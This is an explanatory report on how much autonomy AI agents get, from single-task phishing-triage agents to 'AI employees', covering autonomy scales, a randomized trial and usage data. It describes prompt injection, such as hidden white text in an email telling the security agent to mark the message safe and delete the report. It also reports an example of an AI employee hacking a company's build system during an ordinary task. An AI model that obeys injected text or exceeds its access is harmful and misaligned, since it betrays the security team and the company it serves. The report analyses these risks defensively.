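# AI agent autonomy, from single-task agents to AI employees

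## What an AI agent is and what turns one into an "AI employee"

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to take actions towards a goal. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. With tools, it can also search a database, run a program or send an email. Agents differ widely in how much people leave to them. Some do one narrow job under close limits. In corporate security, for example, agents commonly sort reports of phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Others work for days without supervision, keep notes on what they have learned, log in with their own accounts and hold something like a position in a company. Vendors and journalists call these "AI employees", "virtual employees" or "digital teammates".

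Much of the difference between an AI agent and an "AI employee" is autonomy, meaning how far the agent acts without a person deciding or approving. Autonomy is separate from capability, so a company can require a person to approve a very capable model's actions while letting a weak one use its email system unsupervised.

### The agent loop

A company's security team might set up an agent that only handles phishing reports. An employee reports an email saying that their mailbox is about to expire, with a link to renew it. A small program around the model, called the orchestrator, gives the model a block of text containing the team's instructions, the reported email, and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a request, say to look up when the sender's web domain was registered. The orchestrator runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model then processes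 the whole text again, including the fact that the domain is two days old, and makes another request, perhaps to open the link in an isolated browser. This continues until the model writes a verdict or reaches a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the consequences, repeating these steps until it achieves the goal or exhausts a budget.

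Each result also lets the agent check its work so far. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) calls these results "ground truth" and treats them as crucial at every step. It also warns that errors can compound. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never noticed a mistake would complete a 50-step job without error only about 60% of the time. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, because a command fails or a page comes back empty, so this estimate is somewhat pessimistic. Developers still commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

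The model itself never accesses the mail system. OpenAI describes the same split in its shell tool, which lets a model operate a computer through typed commands. The model can only propose a command, and an orchestrator has to run it and return the output. This lets people add controls before a command runs, since the orchestrator can refuse a request, log it, or hold it until someone approves. Requiring a person to approve an action before it happens is called "human in the loop". Users of Autopilot, an agent that Microsoft released to its first customers in November 2026, can require it to ask them before it carries out important operations, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). The Anthropic guide also describes agents that stop to ask a question when they get stuck, which gives a person somewhat less control because the agent decides when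 to ask.

The loop is also vulnerable because instructions and results both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts come from the people it works for. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an email, web page or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. The phishing agent is badly exposed because attackers write much of what it reads. A reported email might contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling security software to mark the message as safe and delete the report. The possible harm depends on what the orchestrator allows. A successful injection can only produce a wrong label if labeling reports is all the agent can do, but it can do much more harm if the agent can also search every mailbox in the company and send mail.

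### Scripted workflows and agents

The team could have handled the same report with a script. Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows from agents by who decides the next step. In a workflow, a programmer has set the path in code, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow can still include a language model. For example, a phishing workflow might always check the sender and test the link, then pass both results to a model for a verdict, but the model doesn't choose the steps. An agent with the same tools might skip the link test because the sender is plainly forged, or notice that the wording matches another report from that morning and compare the two. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the distinction and stresses that agents adapt to intermediate results.

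Which design is better depends on the task. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to find the simplest solution that works, which may mean using no agent at all. Workflows are predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks. Agents are worth their extra cost on open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Phishing reports fall between the two, because most are routine but a few need steps that no script covers.

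The phishing agent is a single-task agent. It has one defined job, a fixed set of inputs and a short list of permitted actions, but the model chooses the steps within those limits. People commonly use the word "agent" much more broadly. Anthropic found that some of its customers used it only for fully autonomous systems, while others applied it to workflows with prescribed steps.

"Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces one common usage to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, a script has almost no autonomy and the phishing agent has a fair amount. But if an analyst had to approve its every action, the phishing agent would have very little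 autonomy in the sense that matters to a security team, which is whether it can act without a person checking first. This report uses the second sense.

### A forecast from April 2025

This version of the contrast between the phishing agent and the AI employee comes from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, in an April 2025 interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*. Agents at the time typically handled a specific, programmable task, which in security meant responding to phishing alerts and other signs of a threat. Clinton expected "virtual employees" to begin operating on corporate networks within a year, with their own memories, company roles, corporate accounts and passwords, and far more autonomy than agents had then. *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) adds broader responsibilities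 and independent decision-making to this description.

Clinton meant this as a warning and named three unsolved problems: how to secure the AI employee's accounts, what network access to give it, and who is responsible for managing its actions. In an example from the interview that involves all three, an AI employee doing an ordinary task hacks the company's continuous integration system, where programmers' new code is merged and tested before release. A person who did that would face punishment. Clinton asked "who's responsible for an agent that was running for a couple of weeks" before it got to that point.

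On the anniversary, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called the forecast "dead wrong", pointed to security failures and publicity stunts, and attributed such predictions to executives' financial interest in making them. The verdict seems fair on the deadline, since the big launches did not come until the autumn. In September 2026 Meta introduced Muse, a personal assistant whose app reached an estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained*. OpenAI followed on 29 September with its always-on Dots, which Reuters described as agents that pursue users' goals across apps on their own. On 8 October Google announced its Gemini agent, which has its own corporate identity and can pursue a goal across several days, as NDTV Profit's *Google Launches Workplace AI Agent That Acts Like Colleague* reported. However, Sood (2026),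 in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, noted that only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, then announced that Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access programme on 17 November, at first only some in the United States. By December 2026 several large companies were offering always-on agents, but the two aimed most directly at office work, Google's and Microsoft's, were still in limited release.

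Microsoft describes Autopilot in terms very close to Clinton's. Users give it a name, a role and a goal, and it has "its own identity, memory, computer and workspace", according to the company's description in IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026). Clinton's forecast was roughly half a year early if it was about products, but the launches are much weaker evidence if it was about AI employees at work across ordinary companies. In a July press release, Carly AI (2026), a vendor with no reason to play the market down, cited McKinsey research showing that only about a quarter of organisations had scaled up AI agents anywhere in the business.

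"AI employee" is a marketing and press label with no legal standing. Sky News Arabia's *له اسم وصلاحيات.. هل يصبح الذكاء الاصطناعي مديرك في العمل؟* compared Autopilot with a human employee and found striking similarities in accounts, permissions and security rules, but concluded that the agent is still a program, both legally and technically. Autopilot is also billed like software, using metered credits. Light work such as sorting email uses between 5,000 and 10,000 credits a month, and heavy use takes more than 40,000. Mynavi News reports that Autopilot stops working and watching for new events once it reaches the spending cap.

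The label "AI employee" is also a poor guide to what a product does. AiGency Global (2026), a London start-up, launched "AI employees" for sales, marketing and operations in April 2026. The company describes them in its press release as performing "defined operational tasks" inside a customer's existing systems, so they could be single-task agents. A buyer can learn more from a product's parts than from its name.

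### Five things that change

Clinton lists three of the parts separately: memory, accounts and role. The remaining item, much greater autonomy, combines the scope and duration of the work with initiative, meaning whether the agent waits for someone to start it. The table compares the phishing agent with a hypothetical AI employee on the same security team.

| What changes | Phishing agent | "AI employee" in security |
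| --- | --- | --- |
| Range and length of work | One kind of report, a few minutes each | Whatever the team's work throws up, over days or weeks |
| Memory | Nothing carries over to the next report | Notes on past cases, colleagues and how the team likes things done |
| Accounts and permissions | Reads reported emails, attaches a label | Its own login and mailbox, with access to several systems |
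| Initiative | Starts when a report arrives | Starts work by itself, on a schedule or because it has noticed something |
| Role | None; analysts use it as a tool | A name, standing duties, colleagues who send it requests |

Researchers have no agreed list of properties, and the five above are one workable choice. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of agentic systems: they persist over time, act autonomously, pursue goals and operate in open environments. It argues that what is new is a single general-purpose system having all four. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also lists four: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and autonomy. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats memory as its own dimension, alongside autonomy and interactivity. Neither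 list of four includes accounts or role, which matter more to a security chief than to a computer scientist, perhaps because an organization has to issue the agent's login and make someone answerable for what happens under it.

Companies can add the five separately, and existing products combine them in ways that don't fit a single ladder from "tool" to "employee". Microsoft's Cowork does wide-ranging work without initiative. It takes on a whole job, such as a customer briefing or a set of closing accounts, and returns a finished result, but the user defines the task and hands it over. Google's agent can create sub-agents that have an identity but no lasting role. The company describes them as "temporary, job-specific agents, each with their own identity", according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). During set-up, Autopilot has broad access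 but no power to act, because it goes through 30 days of the emails, meetings, chats and files that its user can open but can't send or change anything. A numbered level of autonomy is therefore useful for comparing agents, but it can hide the part that a buyer most needs to ask about.

Google markets its agent with the advice to "give it objectives, not instructions" (Li, 2026, *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*). For the phishing agent, that would mean changing its assignment from labeling each report to keeping the company safe from phishing. A security team would probably do this in stages. It might first let the agent keep notes, so that it can connect a report in June to a campaign in March. Next, the team might have it check suspicious logins, which often follow a successful phishing email. At some point the agent will need to lock a compromised account,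 and someone will have to decide whether it uses an analyst's permissions or its own, and whether it must ask first. Later, the agent might search for threats overnight without waiting for a report, and the staff directory might list it as a junior analyst.

Each change brings its own benefit and risk, and the team could stop after any of them. An agent that remembers every past campaign but can still only attach labels is much more useful than the original, and a successful prompt injection would cause nothing worse than wrong labels. If the agent could also lock accounts, the same injection, hidden in an email, could lock the finance director out on payroll day.

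## How a single-task agent handles a phishing alert

Most of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that about 12% of the emails in a random sample of reports from Microsoft staff were malicious. Someone has to check every report, and Microsoft estimates that one alert can take an analyst up to 30 minutes. A phishing agent's main job is therefore to dismiss the harmless reports without dismissing real phishing.

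### One report from start to finish

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which became generally available at the company's Ignite conference (Microsoft, 2025), is a real product similar to the phishing agent in the running example. Suppose an employee uses Outlook's report button on the email about an expiring mailbox. The report creates an alert, which starts the agent. The agent assigns the alert to itself and adds a tag so that analysts can see it is working on the case.

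It then gathers evidence. According to Microsoft, the agent can analyze the email's text, look at screenshots, consult feeds of known threats and search the company's other security data. It can also "detonate" links and attachments, which means opening them in an isolated environment to see what they do. In the mailbox case, the agent might find that the sender's domain is two days old, that the link leads to a copy of the company's login page, and that the same message is in 14 other inboxes.

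Next, the agent classifies the report as a true positive (real phishing) or a false positive (false alarm) and writes down its reasons. Bono reproduces one such explanation, for a fake notification from the document-signing service DocuSign. The agent cited the urgent wording and a link that redirected to an unrelated domain. It also considered whether the email might be a phishing drill and found no sign of one.

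If the agent decides that the report is a false alarm, it closes the alert, and normally no analyst opens it. This is the only consequential action it takes without asking anyone. If it decides that the phishing is real, it leaves the alert open for an analyst and doesn't quarantine the message. Deleting copies from mailboxes and blocking the link are separate actions in Microsoft's system, and according to Microsoft's *Automate, investigate, and remediate*, they typically need the security team's approval. A company could let an agent quarantine messages too, but its mistakes would then do more harm, because a wrong quarantine hides a genuine email from the person who needs it.

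The agent's permissions match this short list of duties. It can read emails and basic security data and change the status of alerts. If the customer grants only the permissions Microsoft recommends, the agent can't send mail, delete messages or lock accounts.

An analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict can change it, explain why in plain language, and choose to use the explanation to teach the agent. The agent turns the explanation into a "lesson", which the analyst can review before saving, and the system checks it against earlier lessons for conflicts. Microsoft's example of useful feedback is that file-sharing emails should only come from one named provider. "This email should be treated as phishing" is too vague to help. Microsoft also warns that an overly broad rule, such as one against all mass internal emails with attachments, could make the agent flag far too many emails. Saved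 lessons affect later verdicts on similar emails, but the agent carries over only these rules about what counts as phishing from one report to the next.

Microsoft has since begun extending the agent to other alerts, under the name Security Alert Triage Agent. The additions include some cloud alerts and signs of password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. These are still in preview, and so far analysts can teach the agent only about email alerts.

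### Playbooks and what they miss

Before language models, security teams had already automated much of this work with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that software follows when an alert arrives. Palo Alto Networks' *Customize the Phishing Generic v3 Playbook* describes a typical one. The software thanks the employee, extracts addresses, links and attachments from the email, and runs the files and links in a sandbox. It looks up their reputations, checks whether the sender is genuine, and searches for related reports. One step uses machine learning to predict the type of phishing. The playbook collects much the same information as Microsoft's agent.

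The main difference is how the evidence becomes a verdict. The playbook gives the email several severity scores and keeps the highest. If that score is medium or above, the email counts as malicious, and otherwise it goes to an analyst. The advantages of this rule are that the same evidence always gets the same verdict, an analyst can see which check produced it, and the email's wording cannot override a high score.

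But the rule provides no way to weigh one piece of evidence against another. One score raises the severity to critical whenever the case involves a critical user, so the rule, followed literally, would classify a harmless newsletter as malicious because the finance director reported it. It could also miss a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details, which may contain no link or file for the sandbox to test. Harmless emails make up most of the queue, and the playbook leaves all of them to an analyst. By contrast, Microsoft's own playbook closes reports that need no action, and Microsoft credits its work on such automation with cutting its internal caseload of reported phishing by more than 40%.

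A language model can read the supplier email, notice that the request itself is suspicious, and follow up a detail that the playbook's author didn't anticipate. But its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. With instructions that put security first, the models let through 7% of the phishing on average but blocked 57% of the legitimate mail. With instructions to act as an efficient assistant and avoid delays, they let through 55% of the phishing. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, let through between under 1% and 97% of the phishing, depending on the instructions.

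Litvak then found that an instruction to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain worked much better. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. However, the two domains matched in nearly all of the legitimate test emails. On 100 legitimate emails where they didn't match, such as a colleague sharing a document on an outside service, the model blocked 72%. When attackers used the same domain for both the sender and the link, it caught only about 30% of their emails. The models had no tools, and looking up the domain's age would probably have exposed many of these attacks, as it does in the mailbox case. Litvak also left out the slower reasoning models, so the error rates are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The effect of wording on the results is the more useful finding, because customers change the wording whenever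 they write instructions or lessons for an agent.

### The 2025 trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, ran the first randomized trial of the Phishing Triage Agent. Each of the 167 outside security analysts in the trial had a queue of 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had really reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 to be malicious. A control group of 52 analysts got their emails in random order and had no help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. The other 59 got the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

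The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch by switching the agent's verdict and attaching a plausible reason. Each queue contained one harmless email marked malicious and one malicious email marked harmless. This simulated an agent that catches 80% of phishing and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The perfect score on the 93 emails isn't strong evidence that the agent does better than 80%, because an agent that catches 80% of phishing would still catch all 11 malicious emails about one time in 12.

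Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as the control group. Their F1 score, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume a perfect agent. With a simulated agent that was 80% accurate, analysts found about five times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if 20% of the reports were malicious instead of 12%. The fivefold figure is probably the fairest, since it uses Microsoft's estimates of both the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious reports. With the 80% agent, analysts caught 70% of the phishing and the control group caught 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

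All these gains also assume that analysts never look at the emails the agent calls harmless, which is how the product works. In the trial, analysts did look at them, and Bono calculated the gains as if they hadn't. Skipping those emails accounted for 83% of the 6.5-fold gain. When analysts went through the whole queue, the agent saved them about 11% of their time, which was not statistically significant.

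The planted errors produced the most worrying result. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had marked harmless, while the control group missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts emails the agent has marked harmless. The result could also mean that anyone who double-checks the agent's closed reports shouldn't see its verdict first. However, the control group's vigilance also led it to call 35% of the harmless emails malicious.

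Microsoft made the product, employed the researcher, supplied the emails and measured the agent's accuracy. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fairly trustworthy, but it can't show how often the agent makes mistakes on another company's mail. Customer stories don't provide that error rate either. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 analyst hours a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the agent closed.

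### Can an agent be trusted to close a case?

Most of the gain comes from closing reports, so it matters a lot that agents close the right ones. The independent evidence from 2026 concerns other kinds of security alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The attack produced 225 of these alerts, mostly through probes of a web server, and every design missed at least 40.4% of those 225.

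The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when they found something. A search for similar phishing reports would find nothing for the first person a new campaign reached. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made its decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

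Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmlessness or the investigation has been thorough enough. This cut missed attacks to 3.1%. The system sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five designs, but 18% of all alerts were attacks, so nearly all the alerts it sent were real attacks. The team designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, which probably makes its results look better than they would on new ones. All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so newer models may miss fewer attacks. But the new system did almost as well with a small open-weight model, so the design seems to matter at least as much as the model.

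*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognizing false alarms in two small sets of alerts. However, Tsegai and colleagues point out that the benchmark supplies the relevant network recording with each alert. The model therefore doesn't have to work out where to look or notice that it hasn't looked far enough.

### Counting the errors

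Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, of which 500 are malicious. An agent catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It finds 475, misses 25 and raises 190 false alarms, so 71% of its 665 flags are right. The share is this low, despite the 2% error rate on harmless mail, because there are 19 harmless emails for every malicious one. If 12% of the reports were malicious, as in Bono's sample, 87% of the agent's flags would be right.

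The team can also change the threshold, which is how suspicious an email must be before the agent flags it. The middle row below shows the agent just described, and the other two rows use invented rates to illustrate the effect of changing the threshold.

| Threshold | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag only clear cases | 425 | 75 | 38 | 92% |
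| Middle setting | 475 | 25 | 190 | 71% |
| Flag anything doubtful | 495 | 5 | 760 | 39% |

Moving from the middle setting to the most suspicious one catches 20 more phishing emails but adds 570 false alarms, which could take analysts up to 285 hours to review at 30 minutes each. The change is worthwhile only if a missed phishing email does at least 28.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Under the scoring in Bono's trial, where a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one, the middle setting would be the best of the three. A company where one stolen password gives access to the payroll system might reasonably choose the most suspicious setting.

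A playbook's threshold is a number that someone can edit, but a language-model agent's threshold depends partly on its instructions, which control it less reliably. In Litvak's test, agents given the "efficient assistant" instructions let through more phishing than agents given a bare task description, and they also blocked slightly more legitimate mail. A team that rewords its agent's instructions therefore needs to count the errors again, because both kinds may become more common.

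### Why this job is easy to supervise

The team can do that count because the job is narrow. Every case is one email and one question, so the agent's record on last month's reports is a good guide to how it will do next month, at least until attackers change their methods. The team can also run an old and a new version of the agent on the same emails and compare the results.

The team usually learns whether the agent judged an email correctly. An analyst who investigates a flagged email finds out whether the threat was real. Missed phishing is harder to find because the agent has closed the report. Some cases come to light when a colleague reports the same message or an account shows unusual activity, but the team has to recheck a sample of closed reports to estimate reliably how many the agent missed.

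The agent can also take very few actions, which limits the harm a prompt injection can do. If an injection made it classify a phishing email as harmless, it would close the alert and the attack would go unnoticed, as with any other miss. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tests email assistants that can take more actions, and counts it as a failure when they choose to click a phishing link, provide information or draft an unsafe reply.

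A successful injection could still do more damage than an ordinary mistake, because an attacker who finds wording that fools the agent can put it in every email of a campaign. The agent would then wrongly close many reports at once, and analysts don't normally open closed reports.

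## How an agent's autonomy is graded and measured

The phishing agent closes false alarms without asking anyone, but an analyst decides whether to quarantine a message. Researchers have proposed several scales for grading arrangements like this. AI companies have also begun to publish data on how much autonomy people give their agents.

### Five levels, named for the user's part

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by what its user still has to do, on five levels named after the user's role. The table places the phishing agent at each level, using the reported email about an expiring mailbox as the example.

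| Level | Analyst's role | What the phishing agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Looks up the sender's domain when the analyst asks. The analyst plans the investigation and decides the verdict |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the analyst can edit, then tests the link while the analyst searches for other copies |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the investigation and asks for advice, such as whether the company uses an outside mailbox service |
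| 4 | Approver | Reaches a verdict and asks for a yes or no before closing the report or quarantining the copies |
| 5 | Observer | Closes the report or quarantines the copies by itself. The analyst can read the log |

Each step down the table takes away some of the analyst's control. A collaborator can edit the agent's work or take it over, but a consultant can only send comments and wait for the agent to revise. In the paper's example, a research assistant might ask a consultant what they want from the final report, whereas for an approver it picks a format and asks them to confirm it. An observer can't steer the agent and has only an emergency off-switch.

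Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A phishing-detection agent that needed a supervising agent's approval would therefore count as level 4 even if no person saw its verdicts.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The agent in all five rows could have the same model, tools and access to mail. Feng and colleagues set up their example this way to support their main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Even an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background.

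*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) also treats autonomy as a matter of how an agent is configured, while the agent's tools determine its "action space", the set of things it can do. Stein collected 177,436 public agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This shows that agents are gaining the power to act, but download data can't show whether a person approves the actions first.

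*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review that compares autonomy scales, describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher autonomy becomes available as AI grows more capable. Developers can still choose how much autonomy to give an agent if capability only sets a rough ceiling on how much is useful. They could, for example, require a capable agent to ask permission before acting.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for measuring autonomy seems to blur their own distinction between autonomy and capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives it increasing help, first by approving and rejecting its actions and then by giving advice, until it succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. But an agent that handles phishing reports badly,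 closing every one without asking, would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy score. A security team would want to know that this agent acts alone and does it badly.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Developers connecting several agents could then tell in advance which ones will stop to ask for input.

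The certificates could also improve risk assessments. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely alone and another needs a single click of approval. If both were tested only on what they can do unaided, the second would appear safer, although in practice the risks are similar.

A change to the agent's instructions or tools can invalidate its certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates, but it may be hard to tell which updates are minor, since Litvak's experiment with phishing instructions showed that rewording can greatly change an agent's error rate. A certificate also would not measure accuracy, so an approver-level agent could be wrong half the time and still qualify.

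### Older scales

Scales like this are much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it tells the person which action it has chosen, early enough for them to stop it. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

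None of the five user roles clearly covers someone who can stop an action after the agent announces it, although this option would suit an agent that handles phishing. The agent could announce that it will quarantine 14 messages in ten minutes unless an analyst objects. This is faster than waiting for approval and safer than acting without notice, if someone is watching.

The best-known modern scale is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation. Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the car drives itself but relies on the driver as a fallback, and at level 4, the system provides its own fallback. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, credits the standard with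 giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a shared vocabulary, and proposes a similar six-level scale for agents.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also adapt the levels of driving automation. They argue that without grades of autonomy, regulators might apply the same rules to very different agents, which would burden the simple ones and leave the others too lightly regulated.

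### Scoring autonomy from code

The driving standard also considers where the car can operate, but Feng and colleagues deliberately leave the environment out of their levels. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) include it in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They score an agent by reading its code without running it, which is cheaper than a live test and means the agent can't cause harm during scoring. In a pilot, they scored applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Each application got a lower, middle or higher score on each of five attributes, grouped under impact (what the agent could affect) and oversight (how people direct and monitor it).

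| Attribute | Group | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Impact | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Impact | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Oversight | Developer fixes the order of steps | No limit on the number of rounds |
| Human in the loop | Oversight | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
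| Observability | Oversight | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

A few settings determine much of an agent's autonomy. AutoGen, for example, has a human-input setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Under "terminate", the agent consults the user only about when to stop. A reviewer can find this setting quickly.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for never consulting the user, at least in the parts that did most of the work. All ten had logs. Most applications had kept AutoGen's default settings, so a framework's developers probably have a lot of influence over how autonomous the agents built with it are.

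The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to spot, and 0.47 for observability, because a log that helps a programmer may be useless to an ordinary user.

The method can't capture how people and agents behave once the agent is running. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, though both would have a human in the loop. For the phishing agent, the code would show that closing a report needs no approval and that the agent writes down its reasons, but not whether any analyst reads them or how often anyone reopens a closed report. Outsiders also can't apply the method to a commercial product unless the vendor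 shares the code.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Usage data can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to use a tool, from thousands of customers who build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could only look at each of these calls in isolation. Claude classified the data because privacy restrictions kept researchers from inspecting it themselves.

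Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product contributed along with more capable models.

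People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for users with about ten sessions to around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic suggests that people stop approving every step and instead watch and step in when needed. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the shift may just be users eventually changing that setting.

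The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That is an upper bound, because Anthropic found that Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported a human where there was none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions, some of which may have been tests.

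Whether an action is reversible is also hard to judge from a single call. An analyst can reopen a closed phishing report, but by then an employee may have typed a password into the fake login page.

Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It points to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with 50% success, which was nearly five hours. But a time horizon measures how long the task would take a person, and an agent might finish much sooner, so Anthropic warns against comparing it directly with an agent's running time. Its better evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells these agents,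 and its staff are not typical users.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and agents divide decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with about 8 when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude took over the planning. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which are probably the most autonomous and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

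OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the size of the jobs people give its Codex agent. By May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times from the transcripts, so OpenAI treats them as a rough guide. Fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the figures.

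The OpenAI data also show a weakness in measuring autonomy by the length of a turn, which doesn't reflect how many agents are running at once. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which requires several agents running at once, at least two or three around the clock. Someone with ten agents that each work for five minutes may exercise less oversight than someone with one agent that works for 45, even though the turns are shorter.

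Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, because people can run it and see whether it works. A security team can't so quickly check whether its agent was right to close a phishing report, so this evidence is a poor guide to how much freedom the team should give the agent.

### One agent, several levels

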